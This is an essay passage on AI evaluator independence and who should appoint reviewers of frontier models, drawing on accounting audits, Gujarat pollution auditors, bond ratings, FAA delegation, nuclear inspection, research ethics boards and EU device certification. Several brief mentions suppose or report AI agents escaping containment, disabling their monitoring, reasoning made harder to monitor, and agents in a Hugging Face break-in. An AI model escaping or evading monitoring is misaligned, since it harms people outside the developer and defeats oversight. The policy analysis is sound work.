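The case for outside accountability is weaker for choices that mainly affect adult users. If a chatbot refuses too many requests or has an irritating tone, users can see the problem and leave, and consumer law can deal with false advertising. Children and people in a mental-health crisis are less able to protect themselves, which is why the state lawsuits about them are more than product complaints. Those cases call for strong consumer protection, though not necessarily for an evaluator with access to the next training run.

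The case for owing outsiders an account is usually weakest when a developer delays or withdraws a model, because customers lose a benefit but the company doesn't expose them to a new danger. The case can be stronger when a developer restricts access. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI opened its GPT-6 Cyber model to customers of a programme called Daybreak Red after the model found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Keeping such a model away from criminals is sensible, but the restriction also leaves defenders outside the programme without a tool that could find flaws in their own software. Those defenders have a reasonable claim to know how OpenAI decided who should get access.

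## Judging what happens when a company picks its own reviewers

Suppose OpenAI tried to satisfy those defenders by hiring an outside firm to review how it decides who gets its cyber model. They could still object that the firm is unreliable, because it might go easy on a client that could hire it again. Or they could accept that the firm is thorough and honest but object that it lacks standing, because it works for OpenAI and owes them nothing. Critics of companies choosing their own reviewers often make both complaints at once when they say the reviewers aren't independent. But evidence that hired auditors are lenient supports only the complaint about reliability, and a reviewer's excellent record can't answer the complaint about standing.

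### An excellent reviewer can still work for the wrong party

In a divorce, a husband who owns a business might hire an accountant to value it. Even if the accountant is reliable and the figure is fair, the wife has good reason to want her own accountant. A valuation depends on judgement calls, such as how to treat a doubtful debt, and she can't ask her husband's accountant to look into something her husband would rather leave alone. People whose computers an escaped AI agent might attack are in a similar position. Evaluators could find every flaw in OpenAI's containment and report them all to OpenAI, which would then decide how much of the remaining risk those people should bear.

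Conversely, a legislature could set up a public inspectorate with a duty to protect everyone at risk, then staff it with people who do not understand the models or who hope to work for the developers later. The inspectorate would have standing, but it would miss problems that a hired specialist would catch.

The remedies differ too. Checking a sample of a reviewer's work improves reliability no matter who appointed the reviewer. Drawing reviewers by lot would stop a company from picking lenient ones, but any authority to act for the public would have to come from whoever set up the lottery and from the duties they attached to the job.

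A reviewer can have duties to outsiders even when the company pays. US law requires listed companies to hire outside auditors at their own expense, and in 1984 the Supreme Court held that such an auditor takes on "a public responsibility transcending any employment relationship with the client". An AI evaluator has no such duty unless a law or its contract creates one. The public can't instruct or dismiss a nonprofit evaluator, even one that regards the public as its real client.

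Standing matters even to someone who cares only about preventing harm, because whoever commissions a review also has a say in which harms the reviewer looks for. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, Miranda Bogen and her co-authors warn that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the harms that most affect people and protect AI companies more than the public. They cite a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have covered too little to change what employers did. An auditor could do flawless work under a law like that and still miss what job applicants care about.

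### The maxim against judging one's own cause

The legal maxim *nemo iudex in sua causa* holds that no one should be judge in their own case. In Bonham's Case (1610), the English judge Edward Coke objected to a college of physicians that could prosecute unlicensed doctors, try them, and apparently keep part of the fines. A developer that hires an evaluator picks its judge but is not quite judging itself. The maxim applies more directly to the decision to release a model, because the evaluator usually only gives advice and the company then makes that decision itself.

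The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule thinks the maxim is at best a half-truth. In *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012), he points out that American public institutions constantly breach it. Members of Congress set their own salaries, federal judges hear lawsuits about judges' pay, and agencies decide cases they brought under rules they wrote. Regulators also let aircraft makers' employees do some of the certification work. Vermeule argues that many such breaches are sensible, and most of his reasons apply to some extent to AI.

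Sometimes no impartial judge exists. If the courts do not have the last word on the limits of their own power, some other body will have the last word on the limits of its own power. AI oversight has a milder version of this problem, because a government that wants to win a technological race or depends on the industry for tax revenue is not impartial either. We therefore have to compare the biases of the possible appointing bodies. A government with mixed motives could still choose better reviewers than the company under review.

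Expertise is, for now, a stronger reason to let developers choose their own reviewers. The people with the most at stake in a decision often know the most about it, and a frontier developer is well placed to tell which evaluators understand its systems. A civil servant choosing from the same list might pick the firm with the best marketing. This advantage should shrink as evaluators build public records that others can compare.

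Vermeule also defends self-judging as a way to protect an institution from its rivals. The framers of the US Constitution worried about members of Congress paying themselves, but they worried more about letting the states pay them. Alexander Hamilton said, "Those who pay are the masters of those who are paid." An AI company could fairly make a similar argument against letting a hostile president appoint its reviewers, but Hamilton's remark is an equally good argument against letting the company pay them.

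People with a stake in a matter are also more likely to act. Developers invited outsiders to test their models when no law required it, and a strict ban on choosing their own reviewers would have reduced that testing. Letting people judge their own cases can also save money. Vermeule mentions local tennis tournaments, where players call their own lines in the early rounds because referees are expensive. He adds that the calls get more selfish as the match goes on, since the players have less future cooperation to protect. An AI company might likewise accept criticism for years and then resist it when an important release is at stake.

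Vermeule's examples have a safeguard that AI companies mostly lack. Voters can see what members of Congress pay themselves and can vote them out, and the framer Roger Sherman even feared that members would set their salaries too low. The framers also added what Vermeule calls substitute protections, such as requiring a two-thirds vote for either house of Congress to expel one of its members. When an AI company picks its own evaluator, the public can't easily see whether the evaluator asked hard questions, and nobody outside the company can vote its managers out for choosing a lenient one.

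Vermeule's argument does show that critics of self-selection can't just quote the maxim. They need to show that self-selection makes reviews noticeably worse and that a better arrangement is available without unreasonable drawbacks.

### How choosing the reviewer leads to lenient reviews

The simplest way for a company to get a favorable review is to pick a lenient reviewer, which doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. Competent evaluators disagree about how much testing is enough and how worrying an odd result is. A company that hires whoever raised the fewest objections last time will end up with the evaluators who object least. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) cites research showing that companies are more likely to change financial auditors after a critical report. If AI developers behave similarly, strict evaluators will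 gradually lose work to lenient ones, even if no evaluator changes its views.

Evaluators may also soften their findings because they worry, as Bauer-Kahan described, that the company won't let them back in. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will want to keep working with them. This is unusually good evidence that the pressure exists, because Saurous had nothing obvious to gain by admitting it, but it doesn't show that METR ever changed a finding. Evaluators of frontier models also have only a handful of potential clients, far fewer than accounting firms have, so losing any one of them would hurt badly.

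Moore and his co-authors found the research inconclusive on whether large firms, which depend less on any single client, resist such pressure better. They also point out that a firm may be able to afford losing a client when the partner in charge of that client's account can't. A large consultancy that evaluates AI models could have the same problem, since its size would not protect a manager whose career depends on one developer.

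Evaluators would still be under pressure if developers didn't pay them, because they also need access. A foundation could cover all of an evaluator's costs, and the developer could still give it the next model a week late or let it interview fewer people. The evaluator also depends on the developer for facts. After METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in 2025, it acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust and that its methods would not withstand a developer determined to game the review. But METR's follow-up questions also helped Anthropic discover an internal misunderstanding about whether its training methods might make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. A reviewer chosen by the company can therefore find problems the company missed, at least when the company wants to know about them.

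Unconscious bias is the hardest influence to guard against. Moore and colleagues argue that most compromised auditors never decide to be corrupt. People with a stake in a conclusion notice the evidence for it and examine contrary evidence more harshly, while sincerely believing they are being fair. A later experimental paper, *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010), found that affiliation with an interested party easily swayed people's judgements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements were consistent with their public ones, which suggests that they believed what they said. If so, asking evaluators whether they feel independent will reveal very little about whether they are biased.

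This bias can build up over several years. The 2006 article describes how an auditor might come to approve fraudulent accounts:

1. In the first year, the auditor lets a borderline accounting practice pass.
2. In the second, the client goes slightly over the line, and the auditor looks away because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision.
3. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping that the client will fix it before the next audit.
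4. By the fourth, auditor and client are working together to hide what they did.

The paper offers this as a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The same could happen in AI evaluation. An evaluator might accept thin testing of a safety filter for one release because the model is not very dangerous. If the developer then does the same amount of testing on a stronger model, the evaluator can't object without explaining why it was satisfied before.

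How a company frames the task can make this bias worse. People are more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves, and financial auditors approve accounts that the client wrote. METR's 2025 review was similar, since Anthropic argued that the risk was low and METR criticised that argument. METR said that outsiders should also build their own assessments from scratch. This would probably reduce the bias, but it takes much more work and access.

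The 2006 article disputes accounting firms' old defense that they would never risk their reputations for one client, because a lawsuit or scandal is distant and uncertain while an angry client is an immediate problem. Arthur Andersen's leaders overruled the firm's own professional standards group on Enron. Still, the authors conceded that they had only indirect evidence that clients' power to hire and fire auditors made audits worse. Their psychological account explains how auditors could become lenient, but other research has to establish how lenient they are.

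### What a clean report is worth

A simple example shows how much the choice of reviewer can matter. Suppose five evaluators are available who differ only in their probability of catching a serious problem if a model has one: 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. One model in five has a serious problem, and no evaluator ever raises a false alarm.

If 200 of 1,000 models have a serious problem, an evaluator drawn at random, who catches 70 per cent of problems on average, will miss 60 of them. Readers will see 860 clean reports, of which 800 are right and 60 are wrong, so a clean report leaves a 7 per cent chance of a serious problem. More generally, if *p* is the chance of a problem before the review and *d* is the chance that the evaluator detects it, the chance that remains after a clean report is *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

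| Who reviews the model | Problems missed, out of 200 | Clean reports, out of 1,000 | Chance of a problem after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator drawn at random | 60 | 860 | 7% |
| The most lenient, picked by the company | 100 | 900 | 11% |
| The strictest, picked by the company | 20 | 820 | 2.4% |
| All five in private, with the company publishing any clean report | 170 | 970 | 17.5% |

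The last row assumes that the evaluators miss problems independently. It is by far the worst case, because the company can nearly always find an evaluator who missed the problem. A reader of the clean report should therefore be almost as worried as before anyone tested the model. So a company's power to withhold a bad report and hire another evaluator can do more damage than its power to pick one lenient reviewer.

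The third row is the best argument for self-selection. A company that needs people to trust its model can hire the strictest evaluator, whose clean report is much stronger evidence of safety than one from an evaluator drawn at random. This lowers the company's chance of a clean report from 90 to 82 per cent, but the drop is smaller for a company with good reason to think its model is safe. If the company knows that the chance of a problem is 5 per cent, choosing the strictest evaluator over the most lenient lowers its chance of a clean report by only two percentage points. So choosing a strict evaluator is itself a sign that the company is confident.

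This defence works only if readers can tell which evaluator is strict. If they can't, a company that hires a strict one risks a bad report and gets no credit for it. Sensible readers would suspect that the company had chosen the most lenient evaluator, and would put the chance of a problem at 11 per cent whoever did the review. The company would then have little reason to hire anyone stricter.

Specialists can tell to some extent how strict an AI evaluator is. They know which evaluators have found embarrassing problems before, and a reputation like METR's is some evidence of strictness. Most other readers can't tell, and the lack of an agreed standard for a rigorous audit makes it hard for them to learn. Evaluators could make their strictness more visible by publishing how often they detect flaws deliberately planted in models.

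The market may reward strict review of some risks but not others, depending on whose trust the company needs. A business that buys access to a model wants to know whether it will leak customer data, so the developer has a commercial reason to hire a strict reviewer of data security. But the people an escaped agent might attack are often not the developer's customers, and their trust brings in no revenue.

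The example leaves out false alarms, which give companies an honest reason to avoid some evaluators. It also treats each evaluator's strictness as fixed, although fear of losing a contract could make any of the five more lenient. Even the 2.4 per cent figure addresses only the complaint about reliability.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing how auditors get their work comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting plants to hire and pay a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the regulator.

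Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that audit reports under the old system were unreliable, despite its safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, they could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike them off for false reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper one for a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

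The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them into a reformed system that differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
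- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the colleges' readings earned more, with fees ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of the audits wrongly reported that a reading met the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than suspiciously low ones. The reforms cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants improved most.

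The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment can't show how much of this came from assigning auditors at random, which took the choice away from the plants, and how much came from better pay or the repeat checks. They did find some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the reforms depended on one another. If plants could still choose, an auditor would gain from a reputation for leniency despite the checks, and if the fee did not cover the cost of the work, a randomly assigned auditor would still cut corners. This argument about incentives is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

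Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at the plants in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones. This casts some doubt on the common defence that a particular AI evaluator can be trusted because its staff have obvious integrity. The same people may behave differently when someone other than the company under review assigns and pays them and a third party checks their work.

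The effect would probably not be the same size in AI. Gujarat's auditors sold cheap, often worthless reports in a market where people expected them, while the best-known AI evaluators do original research and care about their reputations. Pollution is also much easier to check. Two teams can measure the same chimney with the same equipment and compare their numbers, but no instrument measures whether a developer would notice an agent disabling its monitoring. A second team could rerun some tests of what a model can do, but it would have more trouble checking a judgement that the safeguards were adequate.

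The plants also had a reason to act on honest reports, because the regulator could fine them or cut off their electricity. It reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. AI evaluators usually have no such regulator to act on their findings, so more truthful reports might change developers' behaviour much less.

### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit-rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors once paid for the ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds in 1970, and its competitor S&P did the same in July 1974. Until then, the two agencies often rated the same bond, with the issuer paying Moody's and investors paying S&P. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) used this difference to study bonds issued between 1971 and 1978 in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*

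While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's for the same bonds. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about 20 per cent of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. This lowered an issuer's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved it about $51,000 a year in 1974 money. Since Moody's had rated the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in bond quality can't explain the change.

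S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. This pattern is hard to explain if S&P had merely learned more about companies by working for them. It suggests that the effect of conflicts of interest can be modest on average but concentrated in the cases where the client cares most. If AI evaluation works the same way, we could learn little from frank reports on minor models about how an evaluator would treat a flagship release worth billions.

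The study is about who pays the rating agency, which isn't quite the same as who appoints it. But an issuer that pays can usually choose the agency too, and Jiang and colleagues interpret the higher ratings as a sign of issuers' greater bargaining power. The comparison with AI is also loose because two agencies grade a bond on nearly the same scale and investors later learn whether the borrower repaid, whereas AI evaluators mostly write long reports with no overall grade. The pressure on evaluators could increase if a law made a favourable report a condition of release, since the report would then be worth a definite sum of money, as a bond rating is.

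Having someone else pay can also introduce a different bias. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which participants' ratings shifted with the position of the investor they worked for. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could presumably spot a slanted rating. An insurer that pays for AI evaluations might prefer gloomy ones that justify higher premiums, and a donor convinced that AI will soon cause a disaster may prefer alarming ones. So evaluators aren't necessarily neutral just because developers don't pay them, and informed readers are useful no matter who pays.

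### Shopping for a favourable opinion

Opinion shopping, the practice of choosing an auditor to get a better report, is hard to detect. Companies that change auditors after a bad report often get another bad one, and some earlier American researchers concluded that shopping was futile. But those companies may have been in such poor shape that their old auditor would have been harsher.

In *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*, the accounting scholar Clive Lennox (2000) got round this problem by estimating what report each of a large number of British companies would have received if it had made the opposite decision about whether to keep its auditor. He found that the companies would have received unfavourable reports more often, which suggests that they were shopping successfully. His method also captures companies that shop by staying with a lenient auditor. An AI developer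 that hires the same evaluator every year could be doing this, although it could equally be keeping a good evaluator who knows its systems.

Later researchers have used Lennox's method to test whether opinion shopping makes audits worse. Much of their work is about going-concern opinions, in which an auditor warns that a company may not survive. The American Accounting Association, describing research on many distressed US firms, reports that most shopped for opinions and that this benefited managers at investors' expense. *Opinion Shopping to Avoid a Going Concern Audit Opinion* tests accuracy more directly and finds that shoppers' auditors more often failed to warn about companies that then went under. The difference was clear for companies that had switched auditors to get a better opinion, but not for those that had kept their auditor for the same reason.

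Companies that shop for a favorable audit opinion don't always end up with a lenient auditor. *Same-Firm Audit Office Switches, Opinion Shopping and Earnings Quality* covers US companies that moved between offices of the same audit firm from 2000 to 2015. The successful shoppers tended to choose offices that raised few false alarms, and they reported higher-quality earnings than companies that didn't shop. Some of them were probably leaving auditors who were too cautious. An AI developer that drops an evaluator may have an equally good reason, so outsiders should ask what the evaluator had found before they assume the developer wanted a more lenient one.

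Companies can also shop for individual auditors. Chen, Peng and colleagues, in *Do Audit Clients Successfully Engage in Opinion Shopping?*, studied China, where companies must disclose which partner at the audit firm leads their audit. They found that companies influenced audit firms' decisions to replace that partner, and that economically important clients were more likely to succeed. This makes OpenAI's practice of approving individual members of outside research teams worrying. Even an evaluator with a strict reputation could send its most accommodating people, and readers who saw only the organisation's name would not know.

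These studies are about financial audits, and none of them shows that an AI developer has ever replaced an evaluator over a harsh finding. But in one respect AI developers are freer to shop for a favorable review than the companies studied. A listed company must publish an audit every year, so investors notice when it changes auditors. A developer whose reviews are voluntary can end one early or never commission one, and outsiders may not be able to tell.

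Training more AI evaluators to relieve the shortage could make it easier for developers to shop for a lenient one. *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, a study of auditors' opinions on companies' financial safeguards, found that opinion shopping happened mainly where audit firms competed hard for clients. A developer with thirty evaluators to choose from is more likely to find an accommodating one than a developer with four. If somebody else assigned the evaluators, a larger pool would help, because the assigning body could replace a weak evaluator and have one team check another's work.

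## How aviation, nuclear power and medical research appoint their overseers

Older industries have had decades to work out who should choose reviewers, and their answers differ. A US aircraft maker nominates its own employees to approve its designs, but a government agency can reject the nominees. The government picks the inspectors at American nuclear plants, and the owners also inspect one another's plants. Hospitals and universities appoint the boards that review their medical research, under federal rules about who must sit on them. In Europe, makers of medical devices choose and pay the firm that certifies their products. Each arrangement has failed at least once in a way that AI companies and legislators can learn from.

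### Aircraft makers' employees who act for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft design before the manufacturer can sell it in the United States. For more than 50 years the agency has let manufacturers' engineers do part of the checking, because they know their designs best and the FAA has too few staff to check everything. Since 2009 it has relied heavily on the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme. Under ODA, a company such as Boeing sets up a unit of its own employees, who witness tests and approve designs on the FAA's behalf while the company pays their salaries. The FAA used to appoint these engineers one by one, but ODA let manufacturers choose them.

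The manufacturer must show that its aircraft meets the rules, and the FAA must find that it does. Unit members make the FAA's finding while working for the manufacturer, which puts them in an awkward position. A Senate Commerce Committee document describes a man who had to test General Electric's engines for the FAA while preparing the same engines to pass.

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) concluded that the FAA had delegated too much of its certification work to Boeing. In 2013 the agency gave Boeing 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX. By November 2016, four months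 before the plane was approved, Boeing had 79 of 91. The FAA had meant delegation for well-understood, low-risk items, so that its own staff could concentrate on anything new or critical to safety.

In a survey that Boeing ran in 2016, 39 per cent of the unit's members said they had experienced "undue pressure". The committee also found cases in which members raised important problems inside Boeing but didn't tell the FAA, because no rule required them to. In those cases, a duty to report to somebody outside the company would have helped more than choosing better engineers, since the ones Boeing had chosen were already worried.

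The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and they identified other causes besides delegation. The MAX was the twelfth variant of a plane first certified in 1967, and the approval process concentrated on what had changed since the earlier models. The FAA's own managers also sided with Boeing against their technical experts on at least two safety questions, one of them about the MAX's rudder cables. In a later survey, 56 per cent of the FAA's certification staff said that outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. Over the 20 years before the first crash, while the FAA was delegating, the rate of deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95 per cent. The MAX is therefore better evidence against delegating the riskiest decisions than against all delegation.

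Congress reformed the system in 2020. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, the manufacturer still selects the members of its unit, but since January 2022 new members have needed the FAA's approval. The agency has 30 days to decide on each person, can withdraw its approval at any time for any reason it considers appropriate, and may not hand the power of approval back to the company. In AI evaluation, the company under review currently has the power to veto evaluators, as when OpenAI approves the individual members of an outside research team.

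The reform also made it illegal for supervisors at makers of large aircraft to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA, with personal fines for those who do. The FAA has since issued guidance on interference and on communication between unit members and the agency, most recently in *Updated Policy on Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference* (2024). One weakness is that members must report interference to an office inside the manufacturer, which then investigates.

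An expert panel requested by Congress examined the results at Boeing, where the unit had grown to more than 1,000 people. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, which drew on more than 250 interviews, found that Boeing had reorganised the unit in a way that left fewer openings for interference, but that managers could still retaliate against a member through salary decisions or by ranking them higher on the list for furlough. The government's veto over appointments had not made these reviewers independent of the company that paid them. According to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the agency agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

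The FAA can also take delegated work back. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual plane is safe to fly, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA took turns issuing the certificates for some of these planes, switching each week. The FAA (2026) announced in July that it had seen comparable production quality in both sets of weeks, and it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 planes.

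That is a rare side-by-side test of company and government inspectors, and it counts in favour of delegation. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, and the FAA kept its power to inspect, so the test is weak evidence of how Boeing's staff would behave if nobody were checking. The inspectors were also checking whether finished planes matched an approved design, which is easier than judging whether a new design is safe.

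### Inspectors whom the operator can't send away

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, began posting resident inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s. It expanded the programme after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Most sites have at least two inspectors, who are federal employees and work at the plant every day. Federal regulations require the operator to give them office space and the same access as its regular employees. The operator's staff must not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

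The team that METR has placed at Anthropic resembles the NRC's resident inspectors at least as closely as it resembles bank examiners, a common comparison for embedded AI evaluators. Both the team and the inspectors work inside the organisation and see how it runs from day to day, but they differ in who decides whether they stay. A plant operator that dislikes its inspector can complain to the NRC, but it can't end the posting.

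The operators pay for most of the inspections, because US law requires the NRC to recover nearly all its budget through fees on the companies it regulates. A company's money threatens a reviewer's independence much less when the company must pay regardless of the findings and has no say in who the reviewer is. Those who want AI developers to pay for their own oversight could ask for the same two conditions.

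An inspector who finds a problem can report it to superiors at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has the power to close the plant. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The threat of a shutdown also gives managers a good reason to fix problems while they are small.

An inspector who lives near a plant and works beside its staff for years could become too sympathetic to them. The NRC has therefore long limited inspectors' time at one site, generally to seven years. The drawback is that each new inspector has to learn the plant from the beginning. This would be a bigger problem in AI, where knowledge of one developer's internal systems takes time to build and goes out of date quickly, so a sensible limit for an embedded evaluator might be different.

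Government appointment did not prevent a serious lapse in oversight at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2001 the NRC suspected that reactors of its type might have cracks that could leak, and wanted an inspection by the end of the year. The operator asked for more time, and the NRC let the reactor run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the operator the cost of an early shutdown, even though the company does not appoint the agency's leaders.

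### Why nuclear operators policed one another

Nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, the American utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They fund it, and its inspection teams include people on loan from other utilities. A team typically spends a couple of weeks at a plant, watches the staff at work, and grades the plant's performance. INPO keeps the grades confidential, but the chief executives of the other utilities learn how each plant has done. The industry's mutual insurer also considers INPO's assessments when it sets premiums.

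Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why utilities accepted oversight by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). After Three Mile Island, they believed that one more serious accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against every nuclear plant in the country. Well-run utilities therefore had a large financial interest in how badly run ones behaved. Executives also disliked being embarrassed in front of their peers, and many of INPO's leaders had served in the US Navy's nuclear programme, where they learned a common standard of good work.

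Rees thought peer pressure worked partly because the threat of government action made INPO's opinion much harder to dismiss. INPO had criticised Peach Bottom for years, and the company that ran the plant had largely ignored the criticism. After the NRC closed the plant, INPO delivered a scathing assessment of the company's management, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

AI developers have some of the same reasons to care about each other's conduct. The break-in at Hugging Face involved OpenAI's agents, but the investigations and bills that followed also affected its competitors. A body in which engineers from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI inspected one another would have plenty of expertise. A lack of expertise is the main difficulty with most other appointing bodies.

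In 1979 most American utilities were regional monopolies. A utility in Ohio lost no customers by teaching one in Georgia how to run a safer plant, and it had few secrets that the other could exploit. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers, and an engineer who inspected a rival's training methods would learn things worth a great deal of money. Developers could also use safety findings to slow a rival down. Inspectors who don't work for a competitor would reduce both dangers, but using them would give up much of the expertise that makes peer review attractive.

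Peer review does even less to hold companies accountable to the public. INPO's secrecy encourages plant staff to be candid, but people who live near a plant don't see its grade and rely on the NRC for a public account of its safety. A confidential peer-review group for AI companies, with no public regulator, might make its members more careful, but outsiders would still depend on the companies' word.

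### Research ethics boards

Before American researchers can test a new drug on people, an institutional review board has to approve the study. Congress made such boards a general requirement for federally funded biomedical research in 1974, after the public learned that government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated to study the disease. A university or hospital usually appoints and funds its own board, but federal rules limit how it can use this power to choose its own overseers.

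A board must have at least five members with different backgrounds. At least one must have mainly scientific concerns and at least one mainly non-scientific concerns, and at least one must have no other connection to the institution, personally or through immediate family. Members can't vote on their own studies. Most importantly, officials at the institution can't approve a federally funded study that the board has rejected, though they can stop a study it has approved.

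An AI company could adopt the same rule now by appointing a release board that includes people with no ties to the company and committing not to release any model the board rejects. This commitment would be weaker than the one in medicine because the company could revoke it. A university that overrides its board risks losing permission to do federally funded research. In 2001 the government suspended nearly all such research at Johns Hopkins University after a healthy 24-year-old volunteer died in an asthma study.

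The unaffiliated member is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The institution chooses this person too, and one outsider among several doctors may hesitate to challenge them on technical matters. The board can also meet without the outsider, as long as a majority attends, including a member whose main concerns are non-scientific. A single independent member on an AI company's safety committee would be in much the same position.

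Companies that sponsor drug trials can also pay a commercial board to review their studies. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested how careful these boards were. Its investigators invented a medical device company and a gel that surgeons would pour into patients' abdomens to reduce scarring. They designed a deliberately risky study of the gel and submitted it to three commercial boards. Two rejected it, but a Colorado company called Coast approved it without discovering that the gel, the device company and the lead researcher's credentials were fake.

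Two of the three boards rejected the GAO's fake proposal, but a real sponsor needs only one approval and can keep applying until a board grants it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had considered making sponsors tell each new board about earlier reviews, but it dropped the idea in 2006. The GAO's findings led Coast, the board that approved the proposal, to close within weeks, but investigators had to deceive the board to expose its leniency.

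Commercial boards have become much more important since then. The GAO reported in 2023 that they made up only about 2 per cent of American boards but reviewed 48 per cent of the research on new drugs in 2021, up from 25 per cent in 2012. Part of their appeal is legitimate, because a trial at fifty hospitals goes faster with one board than with fifty. The GAO also found that the government inspected few boards each year and had not worked out how to measure whether they protect the people in the studies. After nearly half a century, nobody could say with much confidence whether boards that an institution appoints do better or worse than boards that a sponsor hires.

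### European device certifiers and the PIP implants

The European Union's system for medical devices is the closest formal equivalent to what AI companies do now. Before selling a higher-risk device in the EU, such as a pacemaker or a breast implant, the manufacturer must get a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national government has designated as competent to assess devices. The manufacturer chooses one of several dozen notified bodies, many of them commercial firms, and pays its fees.

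Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants under this system. For years it filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind, and hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants. Its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, inspected the factory repeatedly but always announced its visits in advance, which gave PIP's staff time to hide the industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland never inspected the company's business records, which could have shown what PIP was buying, and never had the implants tested. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported that an unusual number of implants were rupturing.

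TÜV Rheinland said that it had done what the rules required and that PIP had deceived it. A 2017 ruling by the EU's highest court gave some support to the first claim. The court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, although it had to act if it had evidence that a device might not comply. A French appeal court nevertheless later found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

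PIP picked and paid its inspector, but that may not be why the silicone went undetected, since a government inspector who announced every visit could have missed it too. Better evidence that the choice of inspector mattered comes from the United States, where PIP wanted to sell implants filled with salt water. The FDA sent its own inspector to the French factory in 2000 and then issued a warning letter listing serious manufacturing faults, while the inspector PIP had chosen kept certifying the factory. The comparison is imperfect because the FDA was looking at a different product.

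In 2012 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a manufacturer and a metal hip implant with the same dangerous features as one that had already been recalled. They found a notified body willing to approve it. As with the GAO's gel, the maker of a bad product had to find only one reviewer lenient enough to approve it.

The EU's reform, which has applied since 2021, left manufacturers free to choose and pay their certifiers but made the choice less useful to a dishonest one:

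- A manufacturer can't apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment.
- It must tell a new notified body about any earlier refusal, and about any application it withdrew before a decision.
- The notified body must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product.
- The same lead auditor generally can't handle a manufacturer for more than three years in a row.
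- Experts from other EU countries and the European Commission help to vet each notified body before its government designates it.

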